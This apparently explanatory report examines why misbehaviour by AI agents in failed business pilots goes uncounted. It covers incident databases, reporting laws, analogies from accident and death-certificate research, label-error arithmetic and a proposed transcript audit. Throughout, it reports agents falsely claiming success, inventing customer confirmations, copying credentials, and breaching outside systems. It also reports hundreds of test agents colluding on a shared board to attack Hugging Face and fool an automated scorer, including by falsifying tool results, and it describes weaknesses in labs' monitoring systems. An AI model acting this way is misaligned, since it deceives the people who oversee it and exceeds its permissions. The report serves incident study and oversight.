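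METR believes that most of the 24 public incidents happened during real use rather than in artificial tests. But the catalogue is based on reports from METR and the big developers, which keep transcripts and have people who read them, so it can't show whether agents misbehave less often at other companies, such as furniture makers. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that developers missed or didn't disclose.

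Testing the hypothesis about failed pilots would require records of both the agent's conduct and what that conduct cost. METR's scores cover conduct, and AIID may mention a financial loss but doesn't record what share of it came from misbehavior. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes slightly closer to measuring cost by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. But when an incident involves a risk that the company hadn't disclosed, the comparison can't show whether the incident cost nothing or the company left the cost out of its filings.

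### Bug reports and research papers

The apparent causes of failure can vary greatly depending on the source. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it, and sorted both sets into the same 65 types.

| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
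|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or service failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent used a tool wrongly | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |

On GitHub, 77.3% of the failures occurred while the agent was carrying out its work, compared with 30.7% of those in the papers. The difference remained after excluding the ten largest software projects, and also after limiting the papers to empirical studies of language model agents. A manager might pay for a model that plans better after reading only the papers, but repair the connections to other software after reading only GitHub.

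Programmers write bug reports when something visibly breaks, and a failed connection usually produces an error message. Academics may be more interested in studying planning than expired passwords. Li and colleagues can't determine how much of the difference between the two sources comes from these reporting habits and how much from the systems themselves, so they treat it as a difference in what each source makes visible. Their GitHub searches also ended in August 2025, before many current agents existed.

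The study goes further than most databases in assigning responsibility. Of the GitHub failures, 51.7% were mainly due to the agent, 47.5% to something outside it, and 0.8% to both. For example, an agent's request to another program may fail because the agent made up part of the request, or because the program was unavailable, which is an outside cause. In a sample of 50 failures while agents were acting, 17 had a visible repair. Ten of these had outside causes, and all ten were repaired outside the agent. The other seven were due to the agent, and four of them were repaired in the agent itself.

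But "due to the agent" is broader than misbehavior, because an agent that invents part of a request has usually made an honest error. None of the 12 types that differed most between the two sources concerns gaming or false reports. GitHub would also be a poor place to look for them, because an agent that falsely reports success produces no error message, and the programmer may have nothing to report.

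### What the law requires companies to report

Laws could fill some of these gaps, since a company that has to report an incident can't wait for a journalist to find it. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an event or malfunction that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
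- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act defines reportable incidents by their consequences. An agent that lies to its users doesn't trigger a report unless one of the listed consequences follows, while an agent that causes a death through a mistake that involves no deception does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that providers have between two and 15 days to report. The duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment. Ezell and colleagues point out that it also applies to providers of AI with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, for which it has been in force since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems.

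California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to regulating conduct. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This kind doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

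New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of the largest models. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered cases in which a model acted without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with agreed amendments that bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

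| Law | Who has to report | Is the trigger harm or conduct? | Could a canceled pilot qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | Harm | Yes, if it caused one of the listed harms |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Mostly harm, plus deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Almost never |
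| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Harm, plus some conduct that raises the risk of it | Almost never |

A pilot could meet the European definition if, for example, a recruitment agent unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity. The provider would then have to report the discrimination, whether the agent had been gaming a hiring target or had learned the pattern from old data. A loss of $18,000 on a complaints agent is far below the threshold. According to TIME, the European and Californian laws require only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to be reported.

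The American laws don't require the company that ran the pilot to report incidents. The furniture company could tell the model's developer that the agent had closed complaints without permission and invented confirmations from customers, but the developer wouldn't have to report it under SB 53. The agent had deceived the furniture company's managers rather than the developer, and unresolved complaints about desks aren't a catastrophic risk.

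## How cause categories distort counts, and how large the hidden share could be

If a form has no category for an agent's misbehavior, nobody can count misbehavior from the completed forms. Researchers have studied this problem in workplace accidents, hospital deaths and aviation, where people have been recording causes for much longer than companies have been testing agents. Their results show how far counts based on recorded causes can be too high or too low, but they can't provide a figure for failed pilots.

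### What accident investigators find

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examines eight manuals for accident investigators. Each contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight use what Lundberg and colleagues call complex linear models, and they generally consider factors related to people, technology, organization and information. The researchers conclude that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions, and that those causes typically become the problems people fix.

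An agent fits these four groups badly. It is technology, so a reviewer would probably look for a defect, but the manuals would class closing a complaint without permission as human behavior. Company templates may have the same weakness. But the study only compared documents and didn't measure how many causes investigators missed by following them.

Experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) gave 39 professional investigators a simulated incident involving a worker and a tire. Beforehand, each read a safety report about the unsafe history of either the worker or the tire, though that history was irrelevant to the incident. They then divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tire and other factors. Those who had read about an unsafe worker blamed the worker significantly more than the tire, while those who had read about an unsafe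 tire blamed the two about equally.

The background report mattered less after the investigators saw more evidence, and a short lesson on tunnel vision also reduced its effect. In a parallel experiment, students received one new piece of evidence against the worker and one against the tire. On average, they rated both as supporting whatever they already believed.

A manager who has seen several software projects fail because of bad data may judge a failed pilot in much the same way. But 39 investigators is a small sample, and they had only a small amount of ambiguous evidence, while a pilot's reviewer can ask for the transcript.

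The way someone writes up a failure also affects what readers do about it. In *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018), researchers gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same accident and asked for recommendations. About 28% of the recommendations were aimed at the people involved when the report focused on human error, compared with 8% when it focused on the organization's systems and 5% when it reproduced each person's own account. The reports also contained different facts, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. This makes the experiment more like a company's review, since a finance team that writes "review costs too high" also leaves out what the agent did.

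### Where the search for a cause stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen's *Event analysis and the problem of causality* argues that the cause an analyst names after an accident depends on the "pragmatic stop-rule" used to end the analysis. "Human error" is a common place to stop. Dekker's *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* warns that investigators can easily look back from the outcome and point out where people went wrong, but doing so explains little and may not prevent the next accident.

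Holloway and Johnson analyzed major investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board and found that its reports cited organizational factors more often than simple human errors. But investigating accidents is the Board's job, while the people reviewing a twelve-week AI pilot usually have other work. They probably stop looking for causes sooner, perhaps at "user error" or "poor output quality", though this research didn't examine company AI pilots.

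### Deaths that the form has no code for

The closest parallel to a mislabeled pilot may be a death from medical error. US death certificates use International Classification of Diseases codes. *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) points out that causes without a code, such as human and system factors, aren't counted. It estimates that medical error kills about 251,000 people a year in US hospitals, which would make it the country's third leading cause of death.

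Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, reply that this was simply the average of four earlier estimates. Three came from studies designed to count injuries from medical care, each of which included 14 deaths or fewer. These studies had no stated method for deciding whether an error had caused a death. For example, a patient dying of organ failure may get a rash from a drug that the hospital should have known to avoid. The rash is a preventable injury, but the patient would have died anyway.

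A better method is to start with the deaths and have doctors review the records. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) combined eight studies that did this for random or consecutive deaths. *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* (Oura, 2021) and *Urbanization level and medical adverse event deaths among US hospital inpatients* (Oura, 2022) instead counted the medical adverse events recorded on death certificates.

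| Method | Deaths examined | Share attributed to medical care |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, main cause only | All US deaths, 2018 | 0.16% |
| Certificate, any listed cause | All US deaths, 2018 | 1.13% |
| Certificate, main cause only | US hospital inpatients, 2010–2019 | 0.27% |
| Doctors reread the records | 12,503 hospital deaths in Europe and Canada | 3.1% |
| Makary and Daniel's estimate | US hospital inpatients | About a third |

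Counting a condition whenever it is listed as a cause of death gives about seven times as many deaths as counting it only when it is the main cause. This suggests that a pilot review allowing several causes would mention misbehavior much more often than a review allowing a single cause, even if the reviewers knew the same facts.

Reviews of hospital records find a share of avoidable deaths about eleven times higher than death certificates do. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the certificate codes include unavoidable complications and none of the eight record studies was American. Still, the certificates probably miss most avoidable deaths. Makary and Daniel were probably right about the certificate form, but their estimate is about ten times higher than the record-based one. AI researchers who suspect that post-mortems hide misbehavior could also overestimate how much is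 hidden.

Doctors also make many errors when the cause of death does have a code. *Completing Death Certificates in Hospital Setting* compares Dutch certificates with the patients' medical files and finds major discrepancies in the cause of death in 26.8% of cases. *Survey of New York City Resident Physicians on Cause-of-Death Reporting, 2010* cites a test in which 56.9% of senior doctors and 55.7% of medical students chose the same cause as experts.

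Unlike hospitals, which must certify deaths, companies have no legal duty to record why a pilot project failed, and they don't share a list of cause codes. Their reviewers may have one advantage, because a complete transcript shows what the agent did at each step, while a medical chart contains only what busy people wrote down.

### Reports from people who were there

In aviation, people also report events that could have ended badly but didn't. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system that NASA runs. According to AOPA, an association for aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA had started its own program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency couldn't be the one to receive the information, and proposed NASA instead.

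NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that staff running such a system can often find out *why* something happened by asking the person who reported it. This follow-up takes time, and InvestigateWest describes a period when experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them. Full processing included contacting the person who filed the report.

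These reports can't be used to measure how often something happens, because the number of reports depends on who chooses to write in. Even surveying aircraft pilots directly may not solve the problem. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes a review that concluded that nobody should use data from a NASA survey on safety incidents to measure rates or trends.

A similar system for AI agents could collect good descriptions of misbehavior from employees who would never tell a regulator or a reporter. But employees may not know what an agent did, whereas a flight crew usually knows its own actions.

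### The arithmetic of wrong labels

We could correct the count if we knew two measures of how accurately reviewers label failures. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of pilots whose reviews record misbehavior, out of those that failed partly because of it. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share whose reviews don't blame misbehavior, out of all other failed pilots.

The observed share *p* combines correct labels with false alarms. If the true share is *t*, then

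*p* = Se × *t* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula works only if Se and Sp add up to more than 1, meaning that the reviewers do better than chance.

Suppose reviewers blame misbehavior for 20 of 1,000 failed pilots, so *p* is 2%. If sensitivity is 20% and specificity is 99%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.19, or about 5%, which is about 53 pilots. The reviewers caught 10 or 11 of these and wrongly blamed misbehavior in 9 or 10 others. Their count is therefore far too low, and nearly half of their 20 labels are wrong.

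The table shows the corrected share for other values, with *p* still at 2%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 0% |

At 98% specificity, false alarms alone account for all 20 labels. The same count is therefore compatible with no misbehavior, if reviewers wrongly blame the agent in 2% of cases where it did not misbehave, or with misbehavior in one failed pilot in five, if they never wrongly blame it. If specificity were 97%, the formula would give a negative share, so at least one input must be wrong.

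A small sample adds more uncertainty. If the 2% came from two pilots out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for *p* would run from about 0.2% to 7%. With a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected share could range from zero to about 67%.

Nobody appears to have measured any of these inputs for failed pilots. The published surveys of failed projects don't list misbehavior as a cause, so they can't be used to estimate *p*. If a form has no box for misbehavior, sensitivity is zero and specificity is 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and no other correction can recover the missing data from the form.

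The hospital figures suggest that a sensitivity of 10% isn't absurd. If every death that the certificates attributed to medical care had been preventable, and the 3.1% applied to American hospitals, the certificates would have identified about 9% of preventable deaths. But this is a guess based on another field, and doctors have had much more practice with certificates than managers have with agents.

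### An audit that could settle the question

Rereading the transcripts of canceled pilots could reveal the hidden share directly. No one appears to have published such a study, though companies may have done this privately. In the nearest published work, researchers reread transcripts from tests, as Liu and colleagues did with 100 failed episodes.

The auditors would choose 100 pilots at random from a list of all the agent pilots that a group of companies ended in, say, one year. They shouldn't ask for volunteers or start with pilots that sound suspicious. In the hospital studies that Rodwin and colleagues reviewed, random or consecutive samples gave preventable shares of 1.4–4.4%, while studies that selected particular kinds of patients gave shares from 0.5% to 26.9%. The pilots should also come from different departments. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026)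 reports that models that never failed on refunds often failed with confidential information.

Two auditors would read each transcript independently, without knowing whether the company had continued the pilot or what its review had said. Otherwise they might look harder for misconduct in the failures. They would still disagree fairly often, since the doctors in three of the large record studies had kappas of only 0.40 to 0.49. The auditors should report their own kappa and let a third person settle the disagreements.

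They should also fix their definitions before they start. The Era benchmark made new rulings on unclear cases after its first results, and Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate rose from 17% to 22%, although the model had done nothing different.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that reads complete agent sessions, and human auditors could borrow several of them. The model should describe observable behavior, such as "modified the wrong file", and shouldn't force a failure onto a session that has none. An agent that lacks a permission counts as failing only if it conceals the problem or carries on as though it had succeeded, instead of reporting it. The instruction to choose exactly one main failure for each session is less suitable for an audit, because auditors should be able to record several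 causes, or none.

The auditors would then estimate the cost of each case of misbehavior and recalculate the ROI without that cost. A pilot that would have failed anyway doesn't support the hypothesis. The auditors would open the company's review only after this step, to see what the company had blamed.

The auditors also need about 100 pilots that companies decided to continue. Suppose they find misbehavior in 12 of the failures and 11 of the successes. Misbehavior would then be common, but it would explain few of the failures, unless it was much more expensive in the pilots that failed. Shojania and Dixon-Woods suggest that many hospital patients die *with* preventable conditions rather than *of* them. Similarly, many pilots that fail may contain misbehavior that didn't cause the failure.

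If the auditors find no misbehavior in 100 randomly chosen failed pilots, the true share is probably below about 3%. With a true share of 3%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 pilots without a case. These limits assume that the auditors recognize every case they read. If they recognize only half, the limit for 100 pilots doubles to about 6%.

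Missing records would weaken the result further. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that the logs of deployed agents often lack errors, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. If 40 of the 100 pilots had no usable transcript, finding nothing in the other 60 would put the limit at about 5%, and only for companies that keep good records, which may also supervise their agents better. Even a complete transcript may not be enough. In the Era benchmark, the most common violation was an agent falsely claiming to have changed something, which occurred in 290 of the 918 runs with violations. Checking such a claim may require a copy of the customer database as well as the agent's log.

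The audit would also produce the first estimate of sensitivity, but probably an imprecise one. If the auditors found five failures due to misbehavior and the company had recorded one of them as misbehavior, the estimated sensitivity would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 72%. A useful estimate would need many more cases.

Getting permission to read the transcripts may be the hardest part. They are full of customer data and embarrassing mistakes, so companies are unlikely to give them to a regulator or to a firm that sells agents. The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests giving the job to an organization that can't punish the companies and has nothing to sell.

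### When "misalignment" becomes the easy answer

Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake and blame the agent for failures that people caused. "The agent was misaligned" is a convenient explanation for a manager who gave it last year's prices or never decided what the pilot was for, because it sounds technical and the agent won't dispute it. Reviewers could then stop investigating once they have applied the label, as can happen with "human error".

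Death certificates can overcount a familiar cause of death. *Provider reported challenges with completing death certificates* cites a study in which New York City's records overestimated deaths from cardiovascular disease by 51% among people aged 35 to 74. A doctor who isn't sure why someone died can usually list a heart condition. If "misalignment" becomes the usual explanation for puzzling behavior by agents, it may be overcounted in the same way.

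Some of the labels AI researchers use are broad. Trinh and colleagues' alignment category, for example, includes agents that redefined the goal without noticing, while their logic category includes agents that took a fundamentally wrong approach from the start. The two can be hard to tell apart in a transcript, since an agent that misunderstands a question will also answer the wrong one. Someone who counted the whole alignment category as misbehavior would include honest errors.

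Weak models can fail before their aims affect the outcome. In 14 of the 18 failed Qwen and Gemma episodes that Liu and colleagues audited, the model collapsed, repeating identical calls or filling its context by rereading files. A pilot that used a small, cheap model could have failed this way, and calling the model misaligned would be wrong.

False alarms matter most when real cases are rare. Suppose misbehavior contributed to 20 of 1,000 failed pilots, and that reviewers newly alert to it recognize 80% of these cases but wrongly blame the agent in 10% of the others. They will attribute 114 failures to misbehavior, 16 correctly and 98 incorrectly. The reported share will be 11.4% instead of 2%, and about six out of seven attributions will be wrong. Companies would then buy monitoring software for pilots that failed for other reasons, such as an outdated price list.

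Advocates may also be tempted to keep widening the definition. Shojania and Dixon-Woods describe people who defended the high estimate of deaths from medical error by listing kinds of error it had left out. They object that a patient may suffer several errors but "can only die once", so adding up the deaths attributed to each error overstates the total. Suppose that of 100 failed pilots, 60 had bad data, 50 had poor management and 30 had a misbehaving agent. The three groups add up to 140, and a headline that blamed misbehavior for 30 failures would include some that bad data would have caused anyway.

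A reviewer can guard against both errors by using the same standard of evidence for every cause. To record that the agent gamed its target, the reviewer should have the tool calls that show it and a rerun without the target, and to record bad data, the reviewer should have the faulty records and a rerun with those records corrected. If the evidence supports neither cause, the reviewer should record the cause as unknown.

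## What reaches the developers of the models

Auditing a hundred canceled pilots requires a hundred companies to cooperate. The developer of a widely used model may already have that many former customers. But it must find out what the agents did before it can notice that the same model closes complaints early at a furniture wholesaler, a bank and an insurer, or retrain the model, which it is best placed to do.

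### When a customer leaves

Suppose the furniture company's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can end the contract "for convenience", meaning without giving a reason, and can choose whether to send feedback. Anthropic could learn about the pilot in four ways.

| What reaches the developer | What it would show about the complaints agent |
|---|---|
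| The end of the contract | The customer left |
| Usage and billing data | How much text the agent processed, and when |
| A support ticket | Whatever an employee noticed and took the trouble to describe |
| A transcript | The closures nobody had asked for and the invented confirmations |

Usage data would probably look normal until the company stopped using the agent, because an agent that drafts a reply and closes the complaint uses about as much computing as one that drafts the same reply and waits. If the company had bought its agent from a software vendor that rents the model, the model's developer might see only a small drop in the vendor's usage rather than the loss of a customer.

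The contract also gives the company little reason to complain in detail. It makes customers responsible for checking the model's outputs, and it excludes damages for lost profits and "anticipated savings", which make up most of the loss from a failed pilot. For most claims, damages are capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Even if all of the furniture company's $60,000 for licenses and computing had gone to Anthropic, a lawyer would be unlikely to advise the company to spend months assembling transcripts for a claim of that size. Disputes go to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers would probably not hear of the case.

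### What the contracts let developers see

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers that they won't train models on customer data by default. OpenAI has applied this rule to data sent through its API since March 2023, and customers can opt in to sharing. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit training on customer content and treat that content as confidential. As of July 2026, its *Service Specific Terms* let a customer waive the ban by joining a "Development Partner Program".

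By contrast, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets private users on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their conversations are used to improve Claude. An angry letter about a desk written with a personal account may therefore end up in the training data, but the company's twelve weeks of replies to such letters normally will not.

A developer can store a transcript without anyone reading it. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful use. Its service for running agents keeps working data until the customer deletes it, and customers can't use that service with zero data retention. So OpenAI may still have much of a canceled pilot's record a year later. But it says it keeps this data to carry out the customer's task, and canceling a contract wouldn't prompt an employee to look at it.

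The developers' safety teams monitor mainly for harmful use by customers. In one of OpenAI's arrangements for approved customers, its staff may read content that software has flagged as a possible violation of the usage policies or the customer's agreement. An agent that closes a complaint too early breaks the furniture company's rules, not OpenAI's, so this kind of filter would probably not flag it.

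Developers may see even less when customers rent a model through a cloud company. According to Anthropic's service terms, Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI doesn't give Anthropic access to customers' inputs or outputs, except for a group of "Covered Models", for which Anthropic may keep and review the data. AWS has a matching setting that lets it share data with a model's developer, and some models require it.

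In June 2026, Anthropic required at least 30 days of data retention for its Covered Models, with no exemptions, which briefly gave it a much better view of its customers' work. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected because the rule made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information. By September, the company was backing down. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the replacement, which combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic is introducing it in phases from fall 2026, and customers can meanwhile use its Fable models under the standard policy. OpenAI has announced a comparable system.

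These customers had good reasons. A hospital that lets an agent read patient records shouldn't have to leave copies with a software supplier. But their success means developers will probably see less of how agents behave at work, unless the automated monitoring also covers misbehavior by the agent.

### Developers' records of their own agents

Developers can read transcripts from their own tests and training without asking a customer for them. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests and training. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic already knew of four cases in which Claude models doing hacking exercises had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It was looking for more cases like these and found none as serious.

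In all four cases, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, it called them closer to operational failures. Claude repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in its reasoning, so it seemed to have made an honest mistake after the setup error.

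Anthropic later changed its mind. Its researchers reran parts of the original transcripts with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real had little effect on the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

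The hypothesis about failed pilots predicts this kind of relabeling, and here it happened at a company that had the transcripts, the models and the experts. The first label had some basis. Anthropic still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if it had isolated the tests properly. None of the prompts stated which systems were off limits, and the company found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. The company also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything.

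Anthropic had described milder versions in its system cards. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then found reasons to take part in it. Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for user credentials. Disclosed cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are closer to office work. The model changed an internal research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. In another case, a user asked it to keep a data-processing job running, and it found stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. A manager who saw only the finished draft and the running job would have counted both as successes.

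Developers can also label a problem in a way that makes it look easier to fix. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a critique from the viewpoint of verification and validation (checking that a system meets its requirements), discusses a model that put its delegated task ahead of its user's explicit instruction and took an irreversible action. OpenAI's public account never mentions the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, although two of those rules covered the case. One of the company's remedies was to train the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. That should help if the model forgot the instruction, but not if it remembered and disregarded it.

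The laboratories don't notice everything either. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found new weaknesses. METR had also found several in Anthropic's monitoring earlier in 2026. Anthropic's fourth incident occurred in January, but the company learned of it only in August because its first search had missed a set of relevant transcripts.

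### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misconduct to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports these events, along with the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

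OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

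By then, the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Their reasoning shows they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

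The correction affects which fix a developer would choose. A developer that believed the agents were trying to get the solutions would restrict access to the solutions, but these agents would still have had a reason to attack. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of that reason.

The investigators also found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments like this, and none hid a larger act. They can't rule out that an agent did so, since a better forgery would be harder to find. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and that they aimed most of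 their efforts at the scorer.

METR's catalogue of incidents, described earlier, included no case of an agent erasing evidence from its logs. The newer finding is still a warning to anyone who tests an agent's honesty by comparing its report with its transcript, because that test assumes the transcript is accurate. METR argued in October that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems. More simply, a company with an office agent can compare the transcript with records the agent can't edit, such as the mail server's log of messages from customers.

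OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the planned repairs would work. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how that model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those they note, and they took no payment.

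The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the evidence. The company had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators did not get a set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, until their third visit. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had a sample chosen for one kind of misconduct. An auditor who reviews only the pilots that sound suspicious would have a similar problem.

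Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt's half-joking name for the result, a "slop-vestigation". The report's main findings are probably sound, because the investigators checked what they could by hand and traced messages back to the agents that wrote them, but its individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

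### What a company could repeat

Few companies with a failed pilot could pay for an inquiry like this. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI gave them for free. That is more than four times what the furniture company spent on its whole pilot. It is also roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the computing was used to analyze the messages. The investigators had the agents' raw reasoning, which a company's records often lack, and could question nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate after an attack that had drawn in the FBI, but it has almost no reason to do the same when it loses a furniture company as a customer.

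A company doesn't need all of this to find out what its agent did. If the furniture company had saved its transcripts, an employee paid $45 an hour could have read 100 randomly chosen complaints, at ten minutes each, for a total cost of $750. The employee would have seen the early closures and missing confirmations, and could have given the finance team a better label than "output quality". Finding out why the model behaves this way is more expensive and may require access to its training data.

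### Logs, investigations and shared reports

METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, 2026. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the work or at least review it. They would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then the researchers would try to trace the behavior to particular parts of the training and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause.

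This requires much more access than Wijk and colleagues had.

| What METR wants investigators to have | At OpenAI | At a company with a failed pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps | Whatever the company saved |
| Use of the models involved | Not the main one | Yes, while the developer still offers the model |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Its own employees |
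| Searches of the training data | No | No |
| Retraining without some of the data, to see what changes | No | No |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR that comes closer to the proposal. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

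Both companies agreed to this voluntarily. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of taking credit for independence it hadn't fully allowed. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence, and cites policy researcher Peter Wildeford's comparison with an aircraft manufacturer limiting the inquiry into a crash. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams propose a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. LawAI gives the usual argument for mandatory reporting, that companies may otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious incidents.

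All these proposals are for serious incidents. A federal investigator would not spend a week on prematurely closed complaints, and probably should not. Failed pilot projects need a simpler process, perhaps modeled on the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for aviation. A company could send an independent organization a one-page report with the model's version, its target and permissions, what it did, whether its statements matched the log, and what the problem cost.

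Such a report wouldn't need to name any customer. If ten companies described the same model closing cases early, the developer could write some fictional complaints, set the same target and see whether the model did it again. The developer wouldn't need to see a real transcript, which would avoid most of the privacy problem. Like NASA's reports, these couldn't establish how common the behavior is, but the developer could use them to decide what to test.

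Legal exposure is harder to deal with, since customers who sue could request these reports as well as the company's own reviews. Confidentiality terms offer only partial protection. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, allow either side to disclose the other's confidential information when a law or court order requires it. A private organization could promise not to publish names, but only lawmakers could provide stronger protection, such as immunity.

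Companies and developers both have commercial reasons for secrecy. A company may not want competitors to learn which jobs it tried to automate, and a developer may fear that a list of incidents will become a ranking of the worst models. The one-page report reduces some of these concerns by leaving out the business's name and all its finances except a single cost, but a large developer could often still guess who sent it.

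The remaining cost is the time needed to find something to report. A company that has already decided to stop a pilot gains little by spending another $750 on this search, since the benefit goes mostly to other customers of the same model. The developer could offer a credit, for example $1,000 for each documented case. Companies might then exaggerate to earn the credit, so the developer would have to check the evidence.

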